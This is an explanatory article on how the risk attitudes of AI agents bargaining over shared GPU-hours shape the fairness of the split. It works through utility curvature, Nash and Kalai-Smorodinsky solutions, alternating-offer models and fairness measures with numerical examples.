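# How the risk attitudes of AI agents affect fairness when they bargain over compute and other shared resources

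## Risk aversion, shared resources and what counts as a fair division

AI agents are AI systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. When several agents need the same scarce resource, such as processor time or a budget, they can bargain over how to divide it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists the allocation of compute among stakeholders as one thing AI systems might bargain over, along with legal settlements and payment for the systems' own labor. The outcome depends on what each agent gets if the talks fail, who may make proposals, and each agent's attitude to risk. Risk attitudes affect fairness because two agents with equal claims can get unequal shares if one is more cautious. Economists developed most of the theory with human negotiators and committees in mind.

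In this example, a computing cluster has 60 GPU-hours to give out in each period. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models. Two or three agents want the hours, and each bargains on behalf of a different person or organization, called its principal. When the example involves money, we assume that an hour is worth $2, so the whole pool is worth $120.

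### Utility, curvature and certainty equivalents

A utility function assigns a number to each amount of a resource that an agent might hold. Under the standard theory, an agent choosing between options with uncertain outcomes multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. If every extra GPU-hour adds the same utility, the function is a straight line and the agent is risk-neutral, which means it cares only about the average number of hours. If each extra hour adds less utility than the one before, the function is curved, and its curvature measures how quickly the utility of an extra unit falls as the agent holds more.

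An agent with a concave utility function is risk-averse in the resource, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average amount. Suppose it holds 30 hours and can stake them all on a coin toss for 60 or nothing. The first 30 hours, which it could lose, are worth more to it than the next 30, which it could win, so it declines the bet.

The least an agent would accept in place of a gamble is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values exactly as much as the gamble. For a risk-neutral agent, an even chance of 60 hours or none has a certainty equivalent of 30 hours. For other agents, the certainty equivalent depends on the shape of their utility curve, and most work in this field uses one of two shapes.

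Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) uses the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the amount and a higher γ means more curvature. At γ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral. At γ = 0.5 the formula becomes 2√x. The coin toss between 60 hours and nothing then has an average utility of half of 2√60, or about 7.75. A certain 15 hours has the same utility, 2√15, so the agent values it as much as the coin toss, which averages 30 hours.

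Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) uses the utility function 1−e^(−αx), where α sets the curvature. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse as a safety measure, recommends this function and gives an example with α = 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this α prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It values the coin toss over 60 GPU-hours at about $43, equivalent to 21.5 GPU-hours.

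The two shapes have different effects as the agent gets richer or the stakes grow. The table gives certainty equivalents in GPU-hours for three even-chance gambles.

| Gamble | Risk-neutral | CRRA, γ = 0.5 | CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 0, holding nothing | 30 | 15 | 21.5 |
| 60 or 0, already holding 60 | 30 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| 120 or 0, holding nothing | 60 | 30 | 30.3 |

A CRRA agent becomes less averse to a given gamble as its holdings grow, and when the stakes double, its certainty equivalent doubles too. A CARA agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change with its wealth, but the agent becomes proportionally more cautious as the stakes rise. Whether an agent is risk-averse therefore depends on the stakes. Forethought also considers an agent with an α of 0.000001 per dollar, which would value the $120 coin toss within a cent of its $60 average but is very risk-averse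 over millions.

CRRA predictions about bargaining can change completely depending on whether x counts only the hours at stake or everything the agent already holds, because the utility function is so steep near zero. If x counts only the hours at stake, the certainty equivalent of the 60-hour coin toss at γ = 0.95 is about a fifth of a second of GPU time. From γ = 1 upward, the utility of zero hours is minus infinity, so the agent refuses any gamble that might leave it with nothing.

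Economists compare the curvature of utility functions using −u″/u′, the rate at which the slope falls divided by the slope itself. This measure comes from *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964). Dividing by the slope is necessary because utility has no natural unit, so doubling every utility number doesn't change an agent's choices. For a small gamble, the agent would give up roughly half the variance times this measure to avoid the risk. The measure equals α under CARA and γ/x under CRRA, where α and γ are constants.

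Real agents are unlikely to follow either formula closely, and people don't. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss a classic counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function over money, whatever its curvature, allows both choices. A single γ or α can still usefully summarize behavior over some range of stakes.

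### Why curvature matters when nothing is random

Agents dividing a fixed 60 hours still face risk, because an agent that asks for more makes failure to reach a deal more likely. In DiGiovanni's model, two agents may commit to incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the resource. Here that would be 30 and 42 hours, or 72 in total. Each agent then falls back on whatever it planned to do without a deal.

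Suppose an agent can accept 30 GPU-hours now or hold out for 45, and it gets nothing if the talks collapse. A risk-neutral agent holds out whenever its chance of getting the 45 exceeds 67%. A risk-averse agent with γ = 0.5 needs a chance of at least 82%. If the chance is between 67% and 82%, the risk-neutral agent holds out and the risk-averse one accepts the 30, though both want GPU-hours and neither has a better claim to them. Formal theories of bargaining build on this difference. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' utility gains over what they'd get without a deal. In a simple split like this one, it gives the more risk-averse party less.

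The other source of risk is the next period. Suppose three agents vote by majority, and whoever makes the proposal takes all 60 hours. Over many periods each agent averages 20 hours, but it gets 60 a third of the time and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral agent values this as much as a steady 20, while an agent with γ = 0.5 values it only as much as a steady 6.7. Battaglini and Palfrey (2011), in *The dynamics of distributive politics*, point out that this gives even a selfish proposer a reason to share. If the other two members have nothing, the next proposer can win one of their votes by offering very few hours. If everyone already has 20, it has to offer more, so an even division is harder to overturn and the current proposer's future share is steadier.

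This reasoning assumes that an agent can't even out its own supply of compute over time. Unused GPU-hours can't be saved, so a windfall of 60 is no help next week. But if agents can lend each other hours, or rent more from outside at $2 each, a period with no allocation harms them far less, and they should bargain more like risk-neutral agents. Anyone designing a division would do well to check whether agents can borrow or rent before considering their γ.

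### Four things that can look like risk aversion

An agent that settles for a small, certain share may do so for quite different reasons.

An agent that bargains timidly for compute may simply have little use for more. Zhang, Stafman and Or (2018) present *SLAQ*, a system for scheduling machine-learning jobs that relies on the fact that each further round of training improves a model less. They criticize schedulers that give every job an equal share, because a nearly finished job then gets as much as one in its early stages that could benefit a lot. An agent in charge of a nearly finished job will seem timid when it bargains, but it may bargain harder once it has a new job.

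An agent may also dislike risk itself. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, distinguish this from the falling value of additional units with an example about oranges. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight or none. By the usual definition this person is risk-averse, since the gamble averages four. But if going from zero oranges to three is worth exactly as much to them as going from three to eight, the value they place on oranges fully explains the choice. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral.

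The same test works for compute. Suppose progress on a task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, so that 15 hours get the agent halfway to what 60 would achieve. An agent that values a coin toss for 60 hours or nothing the same as a certain 15 hours is then neutral about risk to its progress. If it values the toss at 10 hours, it is averse to risk itself. If it values the toss at 30 hours, it looks neutral when measured in hours but is seeking risk in its progress. The distinction also seems to hold outside thought experiments. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study of 253 farmers over two consecutive years, found that risk attitude and strength of preference are distinct traits.

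None of this matters much for predicting a single split, because the calculation uses only the overall curve. It does matter for predicting what the agent will do with its next task, and for deciding whether to retrain it or give it a different job.

An agent's caution may also come from its principal. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people, Nate and Kate, who agree on how good two restaurants are and on the chance of getting a table at the better one. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the safe choice, so an assistant that had only their tastes and the odds to go on couldn't act for both of them. The assistant could instead be a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude its developer chose or tightly limited. The difference affects how fair an unequal division is. If Kate's agent gets 20 GPU-hours and Nate's gets 40, a proxy's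 smaller share at least reflects Kate's own caution, whereas with an off-the-shelf tool she may get less because the developer made it cautious.

Finally, the agent may care about equality. A selfish agent with a strongly curved utility function and an agent that dislikes unequal outcomes could both propose 20/20/20, so that proposal alone can't distinguish them. A choice that keeps the agent's own share fixed can. For example, in the last period the agent could choose between two divisions that each give it 20 hours, one giving the others 40 and 0 and the other giving them 20 each. The selfish agent is indifferent between these, however curved its utility function is, while the agent that dislikes inequality prefers the equal division.

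Studies of people suggest that both motives matter. Battaglini and Palfrey saw many equal divisions in laboratory committees, but subjects also voted for very lopsided divisions when they gained from them. Battaglini and Palfrey therefore explain the results with selfish members and a γ of about 0.5. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) had people choose between lotteries and between imagined societies. Median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3, and most people were also willing to pay something to live in a more equal society. The two studies' estimates are far apart, and one study concerned small laboratory payments while the other concerned whole incomes, so it would be rash to carry a γ from one setting into another.

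### The bargaining set-up

Bargaining over a shared resource needs a few rules, and each rule changes the risks an agent faces. The resource here is 60 GPU-hours per period. The fallback, which the literature calls the disagreement point, is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. In a one-off negotiation between two agents, the fallback might be zero hours each, or whatever each could rent elsewhere. The two fallbacks needn't be equal, and an agent with a good one loses less if negotiations fail.

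When the same group meets repeatedly, the status quo usually takes over this role, so the division now in force stays unless a new proposal passes. Battaglini and Palfrey use the following procedure, with three members and 60 units to divide.

1. Chance picks one member as the proposer, with equal probability for each.
2. The proposer suggests a division of the 60 units.
3. The members vote on the proposal against the status quo.
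4. If at least two of the three support it, it takes effect and becomes the new status quo. Otherwise the old division stays.
5. With probability δ the members go on to another period, and otherwise the game ends.

The continuation probability δ determines how much future periods count. The bargaining lasts four periods on average at δ = 0.75 and about six at δ = 0.83. A member's total utility is the sum of its utilities in all periods, with each period's utility multiplied by one more factor of δ than the previous period's.

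The voting threshold determines which risks an agent faces. Under unanimity, an agent can keep what it has in the status quo by voting no, so the risk is deadlock, which hurts most if the status quo is bad for everyone. Under majority rule, two members of a three-member committee can leave the third with nothing, but deadlock is less of a problem. Three kinds of division are common in this setting. In an equal division, which the committee literature calls universal, all three members get about the same. In a majoritarian division, two members share nearly everything, as in 30/30/0. In a one-winner division, which the same literature calls dictatorial, one member gets nearly everything, as in 60/0/0.

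### Measuring fairness

People who call a division fair may have any of at least four things in mind, and these can conflict.

Equality in each period is the most familiar standard of fairness. Network engineers often measure it with Jain's fairness index, which *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) gives as the square of the total, divided by the number of agents times the sum of the squared shares. The index is 1 when all shares are equal and falls to 1/n when one of n agents has everything. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, a report on shared computer systems, proves that moving a little of the resource from a user with more to a user with less raises the index.

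The smallest share in a period measures only how the worst-off agent fared. It's the right one to use when an agent needs some minimum to function at all, such as enough hours to keep a service running.

The long-run average share adds up each agent's hours over many periods and ignores their order.

Equality of utility gains compares how much each agent benefits over its fallback, judged by that agent's own preferences. Utility has no natural unit, so the comparison requires choosing a scale. A workable scale sets each agent's fallback at 0 and its best possible outcome, all 60 hours in every period, at 1.

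Now compare three arrangements for three agents with a fallback of zero. The rotations are complete, so every agent takes each position equally often.

| Arrangement | Jain's index in each period | Smallest share | Long-run average share | Utility gain, risk-neutral agent | Utility gain, agent with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/20/20 in every period | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Rotating 30/30/0 | 0.67 | 0 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
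| Rotating 60/0/0 | 0.33 | 0 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If agents take turns using the whole pool, the division is perfectly fair when measured by long-run average share, but as unfair as possible when measured by equality in each period, because one agent gets everything. Which measure matters depends on whether the agents can wait, since an equal average doesn't help a team whose deadline comes before its turn.

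The last two columns show that if one agent is risk-neutral and the others have γ = 0.5, rotation gives all of them the same utility gain, while equal shares do not. Yet the risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two schemes, and the others are much worse off under rotation. Equalizing utility gains can also give risk-averse agents fewer hours. With two agents, one risk-neutral and one with γ = 0.5, the gains are equal when the risk-neutral agent gets about 37 hours and the other 23, because the risk-averse agent needs fewer hours to reach a given fraction of its maximum utility. A designer who relies on this measure alone may therefore choose divisions that are hard to justify.

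Averages over time also have a weakness, because later periods may not happen. If the three agents take the whole pool in a fixed order and δ = 0.75, the first agent's average share is 25.9 hours, the second's 19.5 and the third's 14.6, weighted by the chance that each period happens. Drawing the order by lot makes the division fair before the draw, but the shares are still unequal once the order is set.

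### The planner's curve

Many systems have no bargaining. A planner, either a person or scheduling software, chooses the division that maximizes some measure of total welfare. The formulas for that measure look just like the utility functions above, so the two are easy to confuse.

Network engineers use a family of allocation rules called α-fair rules. (This α is unrelated to the one in CARA.) The planner raises each agent's utility, or in the simplest case its share of the resource, to the power 1−α, divides by 1−α, and maximizes the sum. Borst, Walton and Zwart (2012), in *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness*, note that each term of this sum is a CRRA utility function, with α in place of γ. As α approaches 0, the rule maximizes total throughput, even if some users get nothing. As α approaches infinity, the rule approaches max-min fairness, which does as much as possible for the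 worst-off user. Setting α = 1 gives proportional fairness, which *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) identifies with the Nash bargaining solution.

In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), α determines how much loss a planner will accept for a better-off party j in return for one more unit for a worse-off party i. The limit is (u_j/u_i)^α units. Suppose one agent has 40 GPU-hours and another has 10, and the planner measures utility in GPU-hours. To give the second agent one more hour, the planner would take at most one hour from the first at α = 0, four at α = 1 and sixteen at α = 2. This limit only matters when the first agent loses more than the second gains, for instance because the second agent's job runs poorly on the available chips.

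Economists use a closely related rule to measure inequality. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) recounts how Anthony Atkinson drew on work about risk aversion in 1970 to build an index with one parameter, ε. The index rests on the equally distributed equivalent, which is the amount that would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everybody had it. This amount is calculated by raising each share to the power 1−ε, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/(1−ε). The index is 1 minus the ratio of this amount to the mean share.

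For a 60/0/0 division and ε = 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent is 6.7 hours and Atkinson's index is 0.67. The same arithmetic gave the earlier result that an agent with γ = 0.5 values a steady 6.7 hours as much as rotating one-winner divisions. In that case a single agent compares its own good and bad periods, while in Atkinson's a planner compares different agents in the same period, and those agents might all be risk-neutral. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) rightly calls ε the inequality aversion "of the judge".

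The choice of ε is a value judgment, and changing it can reverse a ranking. Creedy warns against relying on one or two values. At ε = 0.5, a division of 28/28/4 hours is slightly better than 42/9/9, with an equally distributed equivalent of 17.6 hours against 17.3. At ε = 2, 42/9/9 is clearly better, with 12.2 hours against 9.3, because its worst-off members have 9 hours instead of 4.

The curvature of the agents' utilities and the curvature of the planner's fairness rule can also compound. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) applies the α-fair rule to the utilities that agents accrue, not just to the amounts they receive. If the agents have CRRA utility (leaving out the constant 1/(1−γ)) and both γ and α are below 1, the planner's effective curvature over GPU-hours is γ + α − γα. With both at 0.5, it is 0.75. Even a planner with α = 0, which adds up utilities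 with no concern for equality, will split 60 hours evenly between two agents with the same concave utility function. A designer who takes that even split as evidence that the planner values fairness may be surprised by an uneven split when a new task changes one agent's utility function.

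## Predicting how two agents split a resource

Without a planner, two agents have to agree on a division themselves. Economists predict the outcome in two ways. They either list the properties a reasonable agreement should have and find the division that has them all, or specify the rules of the negotiation, such as who makes the first offer, and work out how rational agents would play. For two agents sharing 60 GPU-hours, both methods usually give the same split, and the more risk-averse agent gets the smaller share.

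### The Nash solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two rational parties with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. Later writers state Nash's theory as four conditions on the parties' agreement.

1. No other available agreement is better for both parties.
2. If the parties' positions are interchangeable in utility terms, they gain equally.
3. Taking away options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the agreement.
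4. Changing the units of either party's utility doesn't change the agreement.

Only the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' utility gains, meets all four. If agent 1 gets x hours, agent 2 gets 60 − x and the fallbacks are f1 and f2, the product is

(u1(x) − u1(f1)) × (u2(60 − x) − u2(f2)).

We can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery between it and the (1, 1) agreement with a product above 1, which contradicts (1, 1) having the largest product. We can then enlarge the set of options to a symmetric one in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. The parties must choose (1, 1) from this larger set by the first two conditions, so by the third condition they must also choose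 it from the original set.

At the best split, moving a sliver of an hour from one agent to the other leaves the product unchanged. The first-order condition is therefore

u1′(x) / (u1(x) − u1(f1)) = u2′(60 − x) / (u2(60 − x) − u2(f2)).

Each side is the proportion by which one more hour would raise that agent's gain, which is roughly the largest chance of a breakdown the agent would accept to get that hour. Suppose the fallback is zero and the agents are about to settle on 30 hours each. A risk-neutral agent would accept up to a 3.2% chance of losing everything to get 31 hours, while a cautious agent with γ = 0.5 would accept only 1.6%. The Nash split gives the cautious agent 20 hours and the risk-neutral agent 40, because at that point both would accept about a 2.4% chance for one more hour.

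An older principle from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, about which party concedes in a standoff, gives the same result. As *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes it, the principle compares what each party would gain by winning with what it would lose in a breakdown. Suppose the cautious agent demands 30 hours and the risk-neutral one demands 40. Winning would give the cautious agent 22% more utility than conceding, and the risk-neutral agent 33% more. The cautious agent has less reason to hold out, so it concedes and takes 20 hours.

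### Splitting 60 GPU-hours

For two CRRA agents with a fallback of zero and γ below 1, the logarithm of the Nash product is (1−γ1) ln x + (1−γ2) ln(60 − x), plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives (1−γ1)/x = (1−γ2)/(60 − x). Agent 1's fraction of the pool is therefore

(1−γ1) / ((1−γ1) + (1−γ2)).

If both agents have the same γ, they get 30 hours each, whether that γ is 0 or 0.95. Against a risk-neutral agent, an agent with γ = 0.5 gets 0.5/1.5 of the time, or 20 hours, and the risk-neutral agent gets 40. An agent with γ = 0.95 gets only 0.05/1.05 of the time, or about 3 hours, and the risk-neutral agent gets about 57.

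A planner who applies proportional fairness (the rule with α = 1) directly to hours maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the agents' shares, and so gives each agent 30 hours. The Nash solution for CRRA agents maximizes the same sum, but with each agent's term weighted by 1−γ. The cautious agent's term therefore has half the weight it has under the planner's rule if its γ is 0.5, and a twentieth if its γ is 0.95.

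Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein treat Nash's theory as a prediction of what rational parties will do and say it has little bearing on what a just agreement would be, although Nash called his solution a "fair bargain". The 20/40 split has a Jain's index of 0.9. On a 0-to-1 scale of utility, the cautious agent gains 0.58 and the other 0.67, so the split looks less unequal in utility than in hours.

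The fourth condition also means that an agent that gets more work out of each hour may receive no extra hours, which a designer may not want. If agent 2's jobs run twice as fast, it gets twice as much work out of every hour. For a risk-neutral agent, or a CRRA agent with a zero fallback, this only multiplies utility by a constant, so the Nash solution splits the hours as before.

The 3/57 split depends on counting only the hours at stake. If the agent already has 60 hours elsewhere that it can use whether or not it reaches a deal, its share of the new pool against a risk-neutral agent rises from 20 hours to 28.6 for γ = 0.5, and from about 3 to about 27 for γ = 0.95. A guaranteed minimum has a similar effect. If each agent gets 10 hours when talks fail, the agent with γ = 0.5 gets 27.8 of the 60. A modest minimum restores most of what an agent loses by being cautious, because that loss comes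 mainly from how bad it is to end up with nothing.

CARA agents behave differently as the stakes grow. Let M be the value of the pool in dollars and m the part that goes to a CARA agent facing a risk-neutral one, with fallbacks of zero. The first-order condition is α/(e^(αm) − 1) = 1/(M − m), which rearranges to

e^(αm) + αm = 1 + αM.

With α = 0.01 per dollar and a pool of $120, the right-hand side is 2.2 and m is about $51.90, or 26 hours. Both sides of the first-order condition then equal 0.0147. For a pool of 6,000 hours, worth $12,000, the right-hand side is 121 and m is about $476, or 238 hours. The agent's share of the pool falls from 43% to 4%. Doubling the pool to 12,000 hours would give the agent only about 35 more hours.

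The fraction depends only on α times the value of the pool. An agent with Forethought's much smaller α of 0.000001 per dollar would therefore bargain over 60 hours as if it were risk-neutral, and its fraction wouldn't drop to 43% until the pool was worth $1.2 million. Agents that divide hours fairly evenly in a small test may therefore divide a year's supply of compute very unevenly, even if neither agent has changed.

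### Why more risk aversion means a smaller share

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is an alternative that replaces Nash's third condition with one about how the agreement should change when the available options improve. It picks the efficient division that gives both agents the same utility gain, measured from 0 to 1 as in the earlier discussion of fairness.

The table gives both solutions in GPU-hours, with both agents' fallbacks set to zero. Agent 2 is risk-neutral unless a row lists a γ for it.

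| Agent 1 | Pool | Nash split | Kalai-Smorodinsky split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ = 0.5, facing an agent with γ = 0.5 | 60 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| CRRA, γ = 0.5 | 60 | 20 / 40 | 22.9 / 37.1 |
| CRRA, γ = 0.95 | 60 | 2.9 / 57.1 | 6.4 / 53.6 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar | 60 | 26.0 / 34.0 | 25.6 / 34.4 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar | 6,000 | 238 / 5,762 | 176 / 5,824 |

Both solutions penalize an agent for being more risk-averse, though by different amounts. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds generally. As Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, replacing any agent with one that is more risk-averse about every possible gamble makes its opponent better off under both solutions. The theorem assumes that the parties maximize expected utility and divide something certain.

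This happens because, when both utility functions are set to zero at the fallback, the more risk-averse agent's function is a concave transformation of the less risk-averse agent's. The slope of a concave function that starts at zero is lower at any point than its average slope up to that point. An extra hour therefore raises the more risk-averse agent's gain by a smaller percentage than it would have raised the less risk-averse agent's, so moving hours from the old split to the opponent increases the Nash product. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the more concave function is higher everywhere between the ends of the scale from 0 to 1. The more risk-averse agent is therefore ahead at the old split and has to give up hours to restore equality.

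In both cases the cautious agent gets less because a small share already gives it much of the satisfaction it could get. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, describe the Nash solution as favouring equality and compare the result to a tax on the party that gets more utility from a given share. The even-handedness that some people admire in the solution is the same property that others criticize for penalizing caution.

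### Offers, counter-offers and the risk of breakdown

None of this explains how two agents would arrive at 20/40. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modeled bargaining as alternating offers. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each party's plan must be its best choice at every point in the talks, so a threat that it wouldn't want to carry out has no effect.

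Two agents have no reason to settle unless refusing an offer can leave them worse off. In Rubinstein's model, refusing does so by delaying agreement. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares that model with one in which each refusal carries a probability p that the talks end permanently. On a shared cluster, this could happen if a more urgent job claimed the compute while the agents were still bargaining.

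Take the agent with γ = 0.5 and the risk-neutral agent again, with zero hours each after a breakdown. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as refusing and making the next proposal. Let x be the cautious agent's share when it proposes and y its share when the other agent does. The two conditions are

√y = (1−p)√x and 60 − x = (1−p)(60 − y).

Solving them gives x = 60/(1 + (1−p) + (1−p)²) and y = (1−p)²x.

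| Chance of breakdown after each refusal | Cautious agent's hours if it proposes first | Cautious agent's hours if the other proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.3 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| 1% | 20.2 | 19.8 |

The agents settle on the first proposal in every row. As the chance of breakdown (p) shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 20/40. This happens because, for any given p, the two possible proposals have the same Nash product (about 178 when p is 10%) and lie on either side of the division with the highest product. As p falls, both move toward that division. But when p is large, the order of proposals can matter more than risk attitudes. At 50%, the cautious agent gets more than half the pool if it goes first.

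If the agents settle to avoid delay, the curvature in the model describes their attitude to waiting, and a γ measured with gambles may not predict the split. Impatience can also produce the same split as caution. When offers follow each other quickly, two risk-neutral agents split the pool 20/40 if the value of a deal falls twice as fast for the first agent as for the second. An observer can't tell from the split alone whether the first agent feared a breakdown or had a deadline.

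The alternating-offers model also distinguishes between two kinds of fallback, what an agent gets if the talks collapse by accident and what it can get by walking out. Binmore and colleagues explain in their 1989 survey that only the accidental outcome belongs in the Nash product. The option to walk out matters only if it is worth more than the agent's bargained share, in which case the agent gets exactly the value of that option.

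Suppose the cautious agent can get 15 hours elsewhere. If it would receive those hours even after the talks collapsed by accident, its Nash share rises from 20 to about 35. If it can get them only by choosing to leave the talks, and an accidental collapse would still leave it with nothing, its share stays at 20, because a threat to leave for 15 hours would not be credible. A designer can therefore protect a weak bargainer much better with a reservation that takes effect automatically than with one of the same size that the agent must leave the talks to claim.

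Other procedures often give the cautious party less too. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), both players choose at the same moment how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The more risk-averse player again gets the smaller share. But the pattern has exceptions, even among models with rational players and agreements that carry no risk. In *On risk aversion in the Rubinstein bargaining game* (2008), Kohlscheen and O'Connell solve the version with delay for a broad family of utility functions and find that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff. Osborne found in a 1985 model, in which the parties lack full information about each other, that an agent's opponent may be worse off when the agent becomes more risk-averse.

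### When the agreement is itself risky

So far, an agent that reaches a deal has been certain to get its hours. But cloud providers sell some compute that they may take back, and a cluster operator can allocate a shared pool on the same terms. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can become an advantage when an agreement might leave an agent worse off than no agreement, because a more risk-averse agent needs better terms before it will sign. Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, tested both the general prediction and this exception in the laboratory.

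Suppose each agent has 10 hours reserved elsewhere and must give them up to share the pool of 60. After they agree, the operator may withdraw the whole pool, leaving both with nothing. Two risk-neutral agents split the pool 30/30 whatever the chance of withdrawal. Against a risk-neutral agent, a cautious agent with γ = 0.5 gets 27.8 hours if withdrawal is impossible, 30.4 if the chance of withdrawal is 20%, and 35.3 if it is 40%. In the last two cases, the cautious agent gets more than the risk-neutral one as long as the operator doesn't withdraw the pool.

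The possibility of withdrawal doesn't change the split by itself. If the agents have no reservations to give up, their fallback is zero, and withdrawal leaves them no worse off than a failed negotiation would. A 20% chance of withdrawal then cuts both agents' expected utilities by a fifth, and the split stays at 20/40.

Uncertainty about the fallback has the opposite effect and reduces the cautious agent's share. Suppose the deal is certain, but the cautious agent's fallback changes from a guaranteed 10 hours to an even chance of 20 hours or none. A risk-neutral agent would value both fallbacks equally because the average is the same. The cautious agent, with γ = 0.5, values the gamble at only 5 hours, so its share of the pool falls from 27.8 hours to 24.

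Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, explain both results by separating two effects of risk aversion. For a family of utility functions that includes CARA, they convert risky agreements and fallbacks into certainty equivalents, which reduces the problem to dividing a fixed surplus. Greater risk aversion weakens a party's bargaining position, which always helps the opponent. It can also shrink the surplus by making a risky agreement less valuable, or enlarge it by making a risky fallback less attractive. The opponent loses only if the surplus shrinks enough to outweigh the benefit of facing a weaker party.

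Their analysis also suggests that the exception will be weak when the bolder party can take on most of the risk, because the surplus then hardly shrinks and caution is a disadvantage again. In the withdrawal example, neither agent has hours left to insure the other. If the risk-neutral agent had a large supply elsewhere, it could promise the cautious agent a fixed number of hours whatever the operator did, and the cautious agent would have less reason to demand a bigger share.

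### Disliking risk without valuing extra hours less

Under expected utility, the predicted split depends only on each agent's overall utility curve, even if the curve comes partly from a dislike of risk itself. Volij and Winter find this suspicious because the Nash solution for two risk-averse agents is a certain division, so it is unclear why the agents' attitude to gambles should affect it.

To separate dislike of risk from the declining value of extra hours, they use the dual theory, the economist Menahem Yaari's alternative to expected utility. Under this theory, each extra hour is worth as much as the last, and an agent that dislikes risk gives less weight to the probabilities of good outcomes. An agent that squares the probability of winning, for instance, values an even chance of 60 hours or nothing at a quarter of 60, or 15 hours. The agent with γ = 0.5 also values it at 15 hours,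 so this gamble can't be used to distinguish the two agents.

Their bargaining results can be quite different. With sure amounts, the probability-squaring agent values hours as a risk-neutral agent does, and the Nash solution gives them 30 hours each. Volij and Winter prove that two risk-averse agents of this kind always split equally, however much they dislike risk. The same is true of alternating offers when the agents are equally impatient and delay is the only downside of refusing.

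But if a refusal can end the talks, disliking risk again reduces an agent's share. When the chance of survival is 1−p, the probability-squaring agent weights it as (1−p)², which is about 1−2p for small p. It therefore treats a small risk of breakdown as about twice as large as it is, and the split against a risk-neutral agent tends to 20/40, just as for γ = 0.5. Volij and Winter don't claim that the dual theory describes bargainers better than expected utility does. Their result is still useful to a designer who suspects that an agent dislikes risk itself, because removing the risk of breakdown may then be enough to even out the shares. Removing that risk wouldn't help an agent that has little use for more hours.

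### Which gambles matter

The theorem of Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler applies when one agent is more risk-averse than another about every gamble. Rausser and Simon show that its conclusion can reverse completely when the agent is more risk-averse about almost every gamble, but not all. For any starting agent, they can construct another that gets more than the starting agent against every opponent, even though it is more averse to all gambles except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad.

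A compute version of their example shows how this can happen. One agent runs a service that needs 6 hours per period. The first 6 hours give it 90% of the utility it could get from the whole pool, and the other 54 hours add the remaining 10% in equal steps, so the agent is risk-neutral above 6 hours. Yet against a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution gives it only 6 hours, because it loses a lot without a deal and gains little from any hours beyond the sixth. The agent with γ = 0.5 gets 20 hours, even though it is more risk-averse about every gamble whose outcomes are all above 6 hours.

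A test using gambles between 10 and 50 hours would classify the service agent as risk-neutral and the other as cautious, and would wrongly predict which of them gets the larger share. Rausser and Simon leave open whether their result undermines the theorem or only shows that the risk of breakdown is a special kind of risk. The second reading seems more useful for predicting shares. They also prove that, for the Nash solution, the theorem only needs to compare agents' risk aversion over the worse outcomes. An agent gets less than a less risk-averse agent would in its place if it is more averse to gambles between breakdown and the share that the less risk-averse agent would have received. When two risk-neutral agents would split the pool equally, those are gambles between 0 and 30 hours, so the risks an agent would take to get from 40 hours to 50 are irrelevant.

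### When both agents are equally cautious

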